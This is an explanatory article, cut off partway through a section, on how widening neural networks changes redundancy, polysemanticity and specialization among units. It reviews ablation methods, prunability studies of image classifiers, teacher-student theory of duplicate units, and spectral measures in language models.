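# How model width and scale change redundancy and specialization among a neural network's internal units

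## What internal units are and what added capacity can do to them

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer consists of many small components. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between them (the weights, or parameters) until the outputs are good. Training also determines what each component does, so engineers who double the number of components don't choose what the extra ones will do. The extra components may duplicate ones the smaller network already had, perform several tasks each, or perform narrower tasks. What they do affects how far a network can shrink without getting worse, how much damage it can tolerate, and whether studying the inside of a small network helps explain a large one.

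### Units, features and circuits

A *unit* is a single neuron, channel or attention head. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple function to the result, often one that sets negative values to zero. The output is the neuron's activation. A channel is the counterpart in image networks, a small filter that the network applies at every position in the image.

Attention heads belong to transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one long vector for each. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its own output to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything that earlier layers have added:

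> starting vector → + attention heads → + neurons → + attention heads → + neurons → … → scores for the next token

Heads bring in information from other tokens' streams, while neurons work on one token's stream at a time. The heads in a layer run in parallel and each adds its result separately, so it makes sense to ask what a single head contributes. Neurons are much more numerous than heads. A layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, as Elhage and colleagues point out, the neurons that have fed into the stream outnumber its dimensions 100 to 1.

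*Width* can mean the number of units in a layer or the dimension of the vector that passes between layers. *Scale* means the total number of parameters. In practice, changing a model's scale changes its width, depth and often its training data at the same time.

A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is French". Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, treat features as directions, which are weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. A direction sometimes lines up with a single neuron. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, they found families of neurons that respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels. Neurons in a family look alike at a glance, but each responds to a different orientation, so they are not duplicates. As the image rotates, one neuron stops responding and the neuron for the next orientation starts. A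 *circuit* is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable task. In the curve circuit, detectors of lines and simpler curves feed into the full curve detectors.

The same network contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A unit like this, which responds to several unrelated features, is *polysemantic*, while a unit that responds to one coherent feature is *monosemantic*.

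### Copying, mixing and specializing

Imagine a text network with a layer of two neurons, one active on French text and the other on any number. An engineer widens the layer to four neurons and trains the network again. It could end up like this:

| Unit | Active on | Effect of the extra capacity |
|---|---|---|
| A | French text | none |
| B | French text, at half the strength of A | a copy |
| C | any number, and also poetry | a mixture |
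| D | only numbers that are dates | a specialist |

A unit *specializes* when it comes to respond to a smaller or rarer set of inputs, as D does. All three outcomes can occur together in one very small layer, so a general claim that wider networks are more redundant, or more specialized, may hold for only some of the units in a layer.

In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) worked out exactly what extra width adds in a simplified case, a linear network that must learn a mixture of tasks through one shared layer. Each feature has a utility, which is the frequency of its task multiplied by how much of the task's variance the feature accounts for. They proved that the best layer of width N keeps the N features with the highest utility. Suppose one task makes up 95% of the data and another 5%, and within each task the variance of successive features falls as 1,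 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's utilities are then 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.059 and 0.038, while the rare task's start at 0.05. A layer of width four keeps only features of the common task, and a layer of width five also keeps the rare task's first feature.

More training does not enable the narrow network to learn the rare task. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues withheld that task for a stretch of training and then presented the missed examples in one batch, keeping total exposure the same. Narrow networks learned a little from the batch, but updates for the common tasks overwrote it before the next batch arrived. Wide networks retained enough to build on. The team then trained language models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with invented tasks at controlled frequencies, and only the larger models learned the rare tasks. The team did not test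 models above 4 billion parameters or models trained for unusually long.

The theorem concerns which features the layer as a whole retains, not how they are divided among individual units. In a linear layer, you can rotate the five retained directions among the five units in any way without changing the predictions, as long as the next layer adjusts to compensate. Every unit might then respond to every feature. A layer can therefore gain rarer features with width and still contain no unit that looks like a specialist.

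### Polysemanticity and superposition

This is also the reason to distinguish polysemanticity from *superposition*, though the terms are often confused. Polysemanticity is an observation about a unit, while superposition is the claim that a whole layer represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Olah and colleagues suspected that superposition made neurons polysemantic, and it may well explain much of the polysemanticity, but it is only one possible cause.

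*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives a two-neuron example of polysemanticity without interference between features. Each of two features starts on its own neuron, and the arrangement is then rotated by 45 degrees. One neuron now carries about 0.71 times the sum of the features and the other about 0.71 times their difference, so both are polysemantic. But the two feature directions are still at right angles, and rotating back recovers both features exactly. With five features in the same two dimensions, overlap is unavoidable, and reading one feature picks up interference from others.

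Mixing can arise even when a network has enough units to give each feature its own. Shi and colleagues describe experiments on such networks, where random starting weights happened to push several features towards the same neuron and a training pressure towards sparse activity kept them there. A wide network full of polysemantic units therefore may not be short of capacity, and a drop in polysemantic units after widening does not prove that superposition has decreased. According to the survey, nobody has yet measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

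### Three meanings of redundancy

A unit is *redundant*, in the strict sense used here, if its activity is a weighted sum of other units' activities. Unit B in the toy layer is redundant because its activity is half of A's. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) test for redundancy by picking a random subset of a layer's neurons and fitting a linear map from the subset to the full layer. If the map reproduces the layer almost perfectly, the neurons outside the subset carry very little information that the subset lacks.

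That does not make B *prunable*, which would mean that an engineer could delete it with little change in the network's output. If the next layer adds A and B together, a French passage produces a signal of 1.5, and deleting B cuts that by a third, to 1. Increasing the weight on A by half restores the signal, so whether B is prunable depends on whether the experimenter allows any readjustment. D is the opposite case. No other unit singles out dates, but deleting D does no harm on test text without any dates. A pruning study that scores its results on common material could therefore discard the rare specialists that the extra width made possible.

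Backup is a third kind of redundancy, which appears only after damage. Suppose a later layer contains a unit E that becomes active on French only when the signal from A and B is missing. Deleting E from the intact network has no effect, and if A and B are deleted instead, E compensates for them. Either test alone would make the deleted units seem dispensable, but the network can no longer detect French if all three are deleted. Researchers call such compensation *self-repair*.

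*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows how badly testing units one at a time can miss redundancy. The experiment tried to identify the attention heads that act as backups in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Ranking heads by the damage from removing each one alone scored between 0.60 and 0.75, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking them by the damage from removing each one after other heads were already gone scored between 0.94 and 0.97.

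### What removing a unit involves

*Ablation* means removing a unit's contribution to see what depends on it. Later layers still take the unit's output as input, so ablation replaces that output with another value. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the unit's average output over a set of inputs, and resample ablation uses the unit's output on some other input.

The same unit can look vital or nearly idle depending on the ablation method. Write a unit's output as a constant average *m* plus a part that varies with the input and has variance *v*. As *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) points out for attention heads, zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the varying one. The average squared change in the unit's output is *m*² + *v* under zero ablation, *v* under mean ablation and 2*v* under resampling, because resampling replaces one varying part with another. For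 a unit with *m* = 10 and *v* = 1, these figures are 101, 1 and 2. If *m* is zero instead, they are 1, 1 and 2, and the choice between zero and mean ablation hardly matters.

In a small transformer examined in *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024), replacing the first-layer heads' outputs with their averages (mean ablation) raised the squared error only from 0.0001 to 0.0002, which suggests that their output barely depended on the input. Zeroing a head that mainly adds a constant could do far more harm. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares zero and mean ablation across several language models. The damage from the two methods correlated at about 0.99 in five models whose average activations are close to zero, but at only 0.54 in GPT-2, whose averages often differ from zero.

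Zeroing components has a reputation as the harsher test, but it can also be too lenient. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes zero as an arbitrary value to the model. According to *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), zeroing even an irrelevant component can give later layers inputs unlike any they normally receive, which makes more components seem necessary than really are. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports tests of the components that its method had identified as responsible for a prediction. Removing them quickly broke the prediction, and the results with zeros, means and resampled values agreed to within seven percentage points. But when only those components were kept and all the others were replaced, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros and in only 3% with resampled values, because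 zeroing the others also removed the components that normally lower the right answer's score.

Replacing activations with their mean can also cause problems. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) notes that if researchers average separately at each text position, the last position of the longest prompt has only one value to average, so the "mean" there is that prompt's own activation and the ablation removes nothing. The paper develops an alternative that searches for the constant that least harms the model's performance.

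The choice of which units to remove affects an ablation result at least as much as the choice of what to put in their place. Random ablation measures how much the network depends on a typical unit, while targeted ablation measures how much it depends on units that the experimenter has reason to think important. In Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a drop of about 41% on school mathematics problems after zeroing five selected heads, and 36% with mean ablation. Removing five random heads causes a drop of about 6%. The same model could therefore be called robust or fragile, depending on which heads are removed. Targeted ablation also depends on how well the selection method identifies important units. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* reports an average drop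 of 7.9% after mean ablation of the top 1% of units for a grammatical task, not much more than the 5.8% from random units.

### Count against share

Suppose a network of 1,000 units has 100 specialists, and a network ten times as large has four times as many.

| | Smaller network | Larger network | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 1,000 | 10,000 | × 10 |
| Specialized units | 100 | 400 | × 4 |
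| Share specialized | 10% | 4% | × 0.4 |

Specialization increases with size when measured by the number of specialized units, but decreases when measured by their share of all units. The share falls whenever the number of specialists grows at a slower rate than the total number of units, even if the larger network has hundreds of specialists that the smaller one lacked.

The distinction also matters for ablation. Deleting 1% of units at random removes about one specialist from the smaller network and about four from the larger. Deleting ten units at random from each removes, on average, 1 specialist from the smaller network and 0.4 from the larger. Whether the larger network appears more robust may therefore depend on whether the experimenter fixed the percentage or the number of units deleted.

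### Why comparing model sizes rarely isolates width

Comparing the small and large models in a published family doesn't isolate the effect of added capacity, because much else changes too. Pythia, a family of language models built for this kind of research (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), is one of the most carefully controlled. All sizes saw the same data in the same order, about 300 billion tokens, but the architecture still varies. The dimensions per head below assume the usual equal division of the stream's width among a layer's heads.

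| Parameters | Layers | Stream dimensions | Heads per layer | Dimensions per head | Learning rate (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 512 | 8 | 64 | 10.0 |
| 160M | 12 | 768 | 12 | 64 | 6.0 |
| 410M | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 64 | 3.0 |
| 1.0B | 16 | 2,048 | 8 | 256 | 3.0 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 16 | 128 | 2.0 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 2,560 | 32 | 80 | 1.6 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 32 | 128 | 1.2 |
| 12B | 36 | 5,120 | 40 | 128 | 1.2 |

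Only two pairs of models, 410M with 1.4B and 2.8B with 6.9B, have the same number of layers and heads. Within each pair the learning rate still differs, and the larger model's heads are bigger, so an attention head is not quite the same unit in both. Equal training data also has a drawback, because 300 billion tokens is roughly 730 per parameter for the 410M model but about 43 for the 6.9B model. A difference between them might therefore reflect how thoroughly each was trained for its size.

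Model families built for use are harder to compare because their sizes differ in more than width. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen, 2025) lists dense models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, with depth rising from 28 to 64 layers. The models up to 4 billion parameters use the same weights to encode tokens and to score the next one, while the larger models use separate weights. After their initial training, the smaller models also learned from the outputs of larger ones, which could partly explain any internal similarity between small and large Qwen models. The language models of Huang and colleagues come closer to isolating width, with 16 layers at every size from 20 million to 4 billion parameters, although the stream, the neuron layers and the number of heads all grew together.

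The image classifiers in much of the older research also differ from language models in that they can often fit their training data perfectly. Doimo and colleagues found that surplus neurons turned into copies only when the network had reached zero training error and the training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Their widest network trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, had 8,192 neurons in its final hidden layer, but it still got about 8% of its training images wrong and developed no copies.

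Large language models are far from fitting their training data perfectly. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that holds at 8 billion parameters (the paper's own models stopped at 1.5 billion), the total is about 3.6 gigabytes. The paper cites a model of that size trained on about 7 terabytes of text, nearly 2,000 times as much. Text can't be compressed that far, so a language model of this kind nearly always has some rarer feature left to learn, and extra units can represent it instead of duplicating other units. This is an extrapolation, since the evidence on copies comes from the last hidden layer of image classifiers, and some duplication may help language models for other reasons.

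## Image classifiers trained at a quarter to four times their usual width

Image classifiers often have many more parameters than training images, and widening them adds parameters faster than units, since doubling the width of two neighbouring layers quadruples the connections between them. Accuracy on new images usually holds steady or improves as width grows, even though the extra parameters would be expected to worsen overfitting, in which a network fits chance details of its training images and does badly on new ones.

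Casper, Boix and colleagues proposed in *Frivolous Units* that a wide network may compute nearly the same function as a thinner one, with the extra width going into units that the function could do without. They call these units frivolous and distinguish two kinds, prunable and redundant. They posted the first version of the paper in 2019 as *Removable and/or Repeated Units Emerge in Overparametrized Deep Neural Networks* and published the final version in 2021.

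Earlier ablation work had linked unused capacity to good performance. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) trained networks on images with some labels shuffled at random, which a network can only memorize, and then zeroed more and more units in random order. Accuracy fell faster in networks that had memorized shuffled labels. Morcos and colleagues proposed that memorizing uses more of a network's capacity, so a random deletion is more likely to remove a unit in use. They also trained 200 networks of identical architecture on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, without shuffling the labels. The five networks that did best on new images tolerated deletions better than the five that did worst. These experiments did not test width, but they suggested that a network could perform well while much of its capacity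 went unused.

### The networks and the two measures

Casper and colleagues multiplied the number of units in every layer by 1/4, 1/2, 1, 2 or 4 without changing the depth. The first layer of their AlexNet, which has 96 channels at the usual width, ranged from 24 to 384. They trained AlexNet and a deeper network, ResNet56, to classify CIFAR-10 images, and used ResNet18 and Inception-v3 to classify ImageNet photographs. Inception-v3 was too large for their hardware above its usual width, so they widened only one of its layers. They also trained small networks with one hidden layer (128 neurons at the usual width) on 1,000 synthetic examples with random inputs. In every case accuracy held steady or rose with width.

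To measure prunability, the researchers recorded the label that the intact network gave each test image, ablated random sets of units, and checked how many labels stayed the same. Prunability is the share of units they could ablate before 20% of the labels changed. Suppose 90% of labels stay the same when a third of the units are ablated, and 70% when half are. Interpolation puts the 80% mark at about 42%, so a layer of 1,000 units would have about 420 prunable ones. The researchers made three random draws and kept the highest result. They used random sets because finding the largest removable set is computationally intractable. Prunability is an average property of the network and doesn't identify 420 particular units to delete.

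Casper and colleagues measured redundancy from the units' activity alone. They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a layer's activity varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. They counted the directions needed to explain 95% of the variance and subtracted that number from the number of units to get the number of redundant units. If a layer has ten units and the first four directions explain 60%, 25%, 8% and 3% of the variance, those four reach 96%, so six units are redundant. This measure is looser than the strict definition, which requires an exact weighted sum.

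In convolutional layers, redundancy treats a whole channel as one unit, while prunability treats each position in each channel as a separate unit. Random ablation therefore removes scattered positions from a channel's output, and the neighbouring positions may still carry much the same information. Morcos and colleagues deleted whole channels, which is probably a harsher test.

### Three ways to double a layer

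Casper and colleagues prove that prunable and redundant units can increase together or separately. They double a layer in three ways that leave the network's output unchanged. For example, the original narrow layer might have one unit with an activity of 2 on some image and an outgoing weight of 3, which contributes 6 to the output.

| What the doubled layer has more of | Activities | Outgoing weights | Contribution | After deleting the second unit |
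|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds | 2 and 2 | 3 and 0 | 6 + 0 = 6 | 6 |
| Prunable units only | 2 and 5 | 3 and 0 | 6 + 0 = 6 | 6 |
| Redundant units only | 2 and 2 | 51.5 and −48.5 | 103 − 97 = 6 | 103 |

When the new unit has an outgoing weight of zero, deleting it doesn't affect the next layer. The unit with an activity of 5 is uncorrelated with its neighbour across the dataset, so it can be pruned even though it isn't redundant. In the bottom row, the units are exact copies, but their large opposite weights nearly cancel, so deleting either one ruins the output unless the other's weight changes to 3. Such weights prove the point, but a training penalty on large weights would discourage them.

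A wide network need not contain surplus units. In an appendix, Casper and colleagues describe inputs whose first bit always shows whether the other bits contain an odd number of ones. A single unit can read the label from the first bit. If there are three other bits, a wider network could instead use eight units, one for each combination of those bits, and need all of them. Both networks would give the same answers, so only measurement can show whether training produces surplus units.

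### What happened as the networks widened

The main result is the gain, the average factor by which the number of prunable or redundant units grows when the width doubles. A gain of two means that their share of all units stays constant. The table gives the lowest and highest gains that Casper and colleagues report for each group of experiments.

| Networks | Gain in prunable units | Gain in redundant units |
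|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 and Inception-v3 on ImageNet | 3.15–3.86 | 1.79–2.20 |
| AlexNet and ResNet56 on CIFAR-10, true and random labels | 1.97–2.69 | 2.21–2.59 |
| AlexNet with different regularizers | 2.70–2.93 | 2.17–2.39 |
| AlexNet with different starting weights | 2.29–2.81 | 2.25–2.42 |
| Small networks on synthetic data | 2.03–2.14 | 2.08–2.45 |

The paper reports that the number of redundant and prunable units more than doubled with each doubling of width, with two exceptions. Redundant units in Inception-v3 increased by a factor of 1.79, and prunable units in ResNet56 trained on random labels increased by a factor of 1.97. Their share of all units therefore fell by about a tenth per doubling in Inception-v3 and hardly at all in ResNet56.

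On ImageNet, the share of prunable units grew by 58% to 93% with each doubling of width. This growth can't continue for long because the share can't exceed 100%. As the share approaches that limit, the growth in the number of prunable units must fall towards a factor of two per doubling. The ImageNet figures are the least reliable in the table because each point comes from a single trained network, while the CIFAR-10 and synthetic results are averages over three.

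Even if the number of redundant units more than doubles when a layer's width doubles, most of the new units may be useful. For example, if a layer grows from 100 units to 200 and its redundant units increase from 10 to 25, only 15 of the 100 added units are redundant. Casper and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They found that the numbers of non-prunable and non-redundant units also increased in every network, though usually by less than a factor of two per doubling. The paper's subtitle, "Wider Networks Are Not Really That Wide", is a stronger claim than this result supports.

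The surplus also grew in networks trained on random labels, which gave them nothing general to learn. Networks of the usual width or wider all fitted at least 99% of these labels, and the number of redundant units still grew faster than width. In ResNet56, the number of prunable units grew only in proportion to width, which fits the suggestion by Morcos and colleagues that memorizing uses more capacity. So a growing surplus doesn't show that a network will do well on new images, and it can't fully explain why wide networks do.

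### Starting weights and the kind of surplus

The kind of surplus unit that appeared in AlexNet depended heavily on the random initial weights. Three standard methods, Glorot, LeCun and He, set the variance of these weights based on the number of connections into a unit. Glorot also uses the number of connections out of it. In AlexNet's second convolutional layer, He gives nearly four times the variance of Glorot.

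With Glorot initialization, wider AlexNets tolerated random ablation much better than thin ones, while correlations between units in the last convolutional layer rose only slightly. With He initialization, tolerance improved much less and the units became far more correlated, an early hint of the groups of units that act as copies in some wide layers. LeCun initialization gave results in between. Drawing the initial weights from a uniform distribution instead of a normal one changed little, so their variance seems to be what matters. An experimenter who measured only prunability would have found a large surplus of units with Glorot initialization and a modest one with He, although both kinds of network kept their accuracy as they widened.

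The choice of measure also affects the conclusion. The 2019 version summarized the whole ablation curve and counted how many other units each unit was correlated with. By those measures, small networks with high-variance starting weights and 10,000-dimensional inputs developed neither kind of surplus. Casper and colleagues described this as a challenge to their framework. By the 2021 measures, all the small networks had gains slightly above two.

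### Visual interpretability

If many units in wide networks are nonessential, the average unit might be harder to interpret. To test this, Casper and colleagues generated images that strongly activate individual units, using eight randomly chosen units in each of 16 layers. They compared ResNet18 at a quarter and four times its usual width, and Inception-v3 at a quarter and its full usual width. They scored the images by the total difference between adjacent pixels, assuming that smoother images are easier to interpret.

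Images from the thin network were significantly smoother in five layers, and images from the wide network were significantly smoother in two, using a 5% threshold in each direction. The other nine layers showed no clear difference. When the researchers scored the images' frequency content instead of their pixels, each network had smoother images in two layers. They concluded there was no consistent trend. The test is weak because a smooth image can still be meaningless to a viewer, and eight units are a small sample of a layer that may have hundreds.

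### What random ablation misses

A 20% tolerance is loose. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a network could stop recognizing two of them entirely and still pass.

Deleting a single channel can reduce accuracy on a few classes far more than it reduces overall accuracy. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) deleted single channels from an AlexNet trained to recognize 365 kinds of place. Deleting a channel that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Deleting the five most important channels for a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, while deleting random channels barely changed it.

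Morcos and colleagues reported that a unit's selectivity for one class is a poor guide to its importance to the network. Zhou and colleagues confirmed this for overall accuracy but found that selectivity does predict how much accuracy falls on the worst-affected class when the unit is removed. They didn't vary the width, so their experiment doesn't show whether the units that a wider network adds are specialists of this kind. If they are, random ablation would tend to make them look prunable.

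Wider networks can also be easier to prune even when every unit contributes to the output. In *Landscape Connectivity and Dropout Stability of SGD Solutions for Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, Shevchenko and Mondelli (2019) studied networks whose output is an average over many units. They bounded the damage from deleting units at random and scaling up the rest. In a two-layer network trained with small enough steps, the bound depends on how many units remain, not on how many there were originally. Similarly, discarding a random half of 10,000 poll responses barely changes their average, even though every response counted equally.

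Suppose a network needs 300 remaining units to keep 80% of its labels, whatever its original width. A layer of 400 then has 100 prunable units, a layer of 800 has 500, and a layer of 1,600 has 1,300. The first doubling of width multiplies the number of prunable units by 5 and the second by 2.6, both well above two, even though every unit contributes equally. In Shevchenko and Mondelli's experiments, deleting half the neurons from each layer of a network with 12,800 per layer raised the error by 0.35 percentage points for a two-layer network on handwritten digits, and by 1 point for a three-layer network on CIFAR-10. The theorem doesn't cover a ResNet18 trained in the ordinary way, but it offers a rival explanation for the large prunability gains, and random ablation can't distinguish between the two explanations.

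### What the 95% threshold misses

The redundancy measure assumes that directions with little variance are dispensable. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to output two features of its input, one simple and one complicated. It output both perfectly on new examples, but in the layer just before the output, the simple feature explained over 50% of the variance and the complicated one only about 5%. If that 5% fell in the weakest directions, a 95% threshold would discard the complicated feature. According to *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), the variance a feature explains also depends on how common it is and how early the network learned it, so rare features are also at risk.

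*Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) reports that wide or deep image classifiers can contain consecutive layers in which a single direction dominates the variance. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) traces this effect to a small group of images that produce very large activations, often because they share a background colour. Excluding the 10% most dominant images greatly reduced that direction's share of the variance. The effect appears in networks that are large for their training set, such as some ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. A few images with blue backgrounds could therefore make hundreds of units in a layer look redundant. Repeating the redundancy count without the dominant images would show how much of the gain in redundancy remains.

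The baseline is uncertain as well. Casper and colleagues argue that an untrained network should have a gain of two on both measures on average, so any higher gain reflects training. That is reasonable for prunability, because units with random weights contribute equally on average and deleting a tenth of them does the same harm at any width. It is less convincing for redundancy, because units that only compute weighted sums of ten inputs can vary in at most ten independent directions. Of 20 such units, 10 are redundant, and of 40, 30 are redundant, so doubling the number of units gives a gain of three before any training. The units in these experiments also set negative values to zero, which relaxes the limit, but simple inputs could still push the redundancy gain above two before training.

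### Whether the result extends to language models

The CIFAR-10 networks had enough spare capacity at their usual width to memorize random labels. Large language models rarely do, so the units added by widening them may not be surplus.

The closest comparison is in Jha and Reagen's *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025). They trained language models with nominal sizes of 70, 130 and 250 million parameters, and varied the number of neurons per layer from one to eight times the dimension of the residual stream. They then used two methods to count the directions in which the neurons' activity varies. One responds mainly to the few strongest directions, and the other, based on entropy, gives more weight to weaker ones. For the ten-unit layer described earlier, the counts would be 2.3 and 3.2, compared with 4 for the 95% threshold, so they aren't interchangeable with Casper and colleagues'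 measure of redundancy.

Each doubling of width multiplied the number of dominant directions by only about 1.3 to 1.5, while it multiplied the entropy-based count by about 1.8 to 2.1. In the largest model, widening each layer from 768 to 6,144 neurons raised the dominant count from 20 to 80, which lowered it from 2.6% to 1.3% of the neurons. The entropy-based count rose from 221 to 1,777 and stayed at 29% of the neurons. The results were erratic at intermediate widths, especially for the dominant directions.

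A wider language model looks increasingly redundant when judged by its dominant directions, much like the classifiers, although by the entropy-based count it uses nearly all of its extra width. Jha and Reagen lean towards the first reading and suggest trimming the low-variance directions. But if wider layers add rarer features, as Huang and colleagues proved for their simplified network, those features would explain little of the variance and would lie in the directions being trimmed. Pruning a language model and then testing it on rare material would be a better guide to redundancy than any count of directions.

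## Wide layers whose units become copies of one another

Surplus units in an image classifier are hard to count, partly because nobody knows how many units the task requires. Theorists get around this by using a small "teacher" network with fixed weights to label examples, then training a "student" network on those labels. If the teacher has four hidden units and the student has ten, the student has six more than it needs, and a researcher can see what happened to them by comparing the two networks' weights.

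### Students with more units than their teacher

In *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019) worked out what happens to the student's extra units when the student and teacher networks each have one hidden layer. The inputs were random numbers, the labels included a little random noise, and the student saw each example only once. Each hidden unit computed a weighted sum of the inputs, passed it through an S-shaped function and multiplied the result by an outgoing weight. The error was half the average squared difference between the student's output and the teacher's.

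Goldt and colleagues measured the overlap between a student unit and a teacher unit by multiplying their incoming weights one by one and averaging the products. This overlap is about 1 for a match and about 0 for unrelated units. Early in training, all the student units had roughly the same overlap with all the teacher units, and the error stalled. The student units then aligned with individual teacher units, and the error dropped sharply.

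What the surplus units did next depended on which weights were free to change. In one set of experiments, Goldt and colleagues trained only the incoming weights and held every outgoing weight at 1. Two student units can't share a teacher unit under this rule, because together they would contribute twice the right amount. One student unit matched each teacher unit, and the incoming weights of the surplus units shrank towards zero. They never quite settled there, because the noise in each new label jolted them again. For a small learning rate η, label noise with variance σ², M teacher units and L surplus student units, the final error is approximately

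> (ησ² / 2π) × (L + M/√3)

By this formula, a surplus unit adds √3 (about 1.7) times as much error as a useful one. The S-shaped function is steepest at zero, so a unit with near-zero weights passes on all of its jitter, while a useful unit is often on a flatter part of the curve and passes on less. Weight decay did not help oversized students in any of Goldt and colleagues' experiments. Without label noise, the final error was zero at any width, even with surplus units.

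Training the outgoing weights as well reversed the result. In a student with five units and a teacher with two, two student units aligned with one teacher unit and three with the other. The outgoing weights in each group added up to roughly the teacher unit's weight, so the student was averaging several noisy estimates of each teacher unit. Goldt and colleagues call this the denoising solution. For a teacher with a single unit and a small learning rate, their formulas give these final errors, relative to a student with one unit:

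| Student units | Only incoming weights trained | Both sets of weights trained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 6.2 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 13.1 | 0.125 |

The extra units were the same in both cases, but they could become useful copies only if the network could divide a teacher unit's outgoing weight among them.

This theory applies less well to modern image classifiers than the table suggests, because those classifiers mostly use ReLU units, which set negative values to zero. In ReLU students with both sets of weights trained, the error stayed flat as width grew. Goldt and colleagues suggest that the student units didn't align one by one with teacher units, since a different set of ReLU units can easily produce the same sum. Students with S-shaped units didn't always reach the denoising solution either, and large ones could spend a long time with their units unevenly divided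 among the teacher's.

### Duplicates and idle units

Goldt and colleagues found copies in trained students. Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, proved that when a student matches its teacher perfectly, each of its units either duplicates a teacher unit or belongs to a group whose contributions cancel. The proof assumes one hidden layer, no label noise, examples that cover every possible input and an activation function without certain symmetries. It also assumes that the smallest network that can match the teacher is unique, apart from the order of its units.

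Common activation functions do have such symmetries, and most networks add a constant, or bias, to each unit's weighted sum. Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2023), in *Expand-and-Cluster*, extended the catalogue to cover these cases. The main types differ in what happens when an experimenter deletes a single unit:

| Type of unit | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights | Effect of deleting one |
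|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | same as a teacher unit's | add up to the teacher unit's | part of that unit's signal disappears |
| Idle | anything | zero | none |
| Member of a cancelling group | same as the rest of the group | add up to zero | the rest no longer cancel |
| Constant | zero, with only a bias | anything | the next layer's input shifts by a fixed amount |

With ReLU and several similar activation functions, groups of units can also combine into a straight-line function of the input, which other units then correct.

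Idle units are the only ones in the table that an experimenter can always delete individually without adjusting anything else. Şimşek and colleagues trained 50 students with ten units each on a four-unit teacher, and all 50 matched it almost exactly. Each student needed four units, so 300 of the 500 were surplus. Only 34 were idle, with an outgoing weight of zero, and another 54 were in cancelling pairs. Deleting units one at a time would therefore make these students appear to have few surplus units. The result would also depend on the deletion method, since a constant unit would look important under zero ablation and dispensable under mean ablation.

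Even if the extra units are unnecessary once training ends, they make the solution easier to find. In another experiment by Şimşek and colleagues, students with five units often got stuck before matching a four-unit teacher, while students with 45 units matched it consistently. They explain this by counting the ways a wide network can reproduce what smaller networks do. It can reproduce a small network's perfect solution by duplicating units, reordering them or adding idle ones. It can also reproduce the points where smaller networks get stuck, but in fewer ways, because those points can't include idle units. As width grows, the variants of the perfect solution come to vastly outnumber the variants of those points. This count does not show which solutions training will reach, however, and Martinelli and colleagues describe it as a static view of the problem. In their own experiments on 150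 teachers designed to be difficult, wider students did reach near-zero error more often.

Martinelli and colleagues also used the surplus units to recover the teacher. They trained several wide students and grouped units with similar incoming weights across all of them. Duplicates of teacher units recurred across students, while the other surplus units pointed in different directions each time, so the researchers could discard them. With students four times as wide as the teacher, the method identified 118 of the 150 teachers, and 111 of the reconstructed networks had exactly the right number of units. For one four-unit teacher, none of 20 students of the same size matched it directly, but the researchers could recover it from every wider student.

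The method also worked on teachers trained to classify real images. It recovered a 256-unit network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with less than 1% excess units. It did worst on a 64-unit ReLU network trained on CIFAR-10, where the reconstruction had nearly twice as many units as the original. Three standard pruning methods tried on an MNIST teacher could not reach the teacher's size while reproducing its outputs accurately, so standard pruning can fail even when a layer is highly redundant.

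### Interchangeable subsets in image classifiers

Because a classifier trained on photographs has no teacher to compare it with, Doimo and colleagues tested whether different parts of a layer could do the same job. They kept a random subset of the units in a trained network's last hidden layer and set the others to zero, without retraining the network. They drew 500 random subsets of each size.

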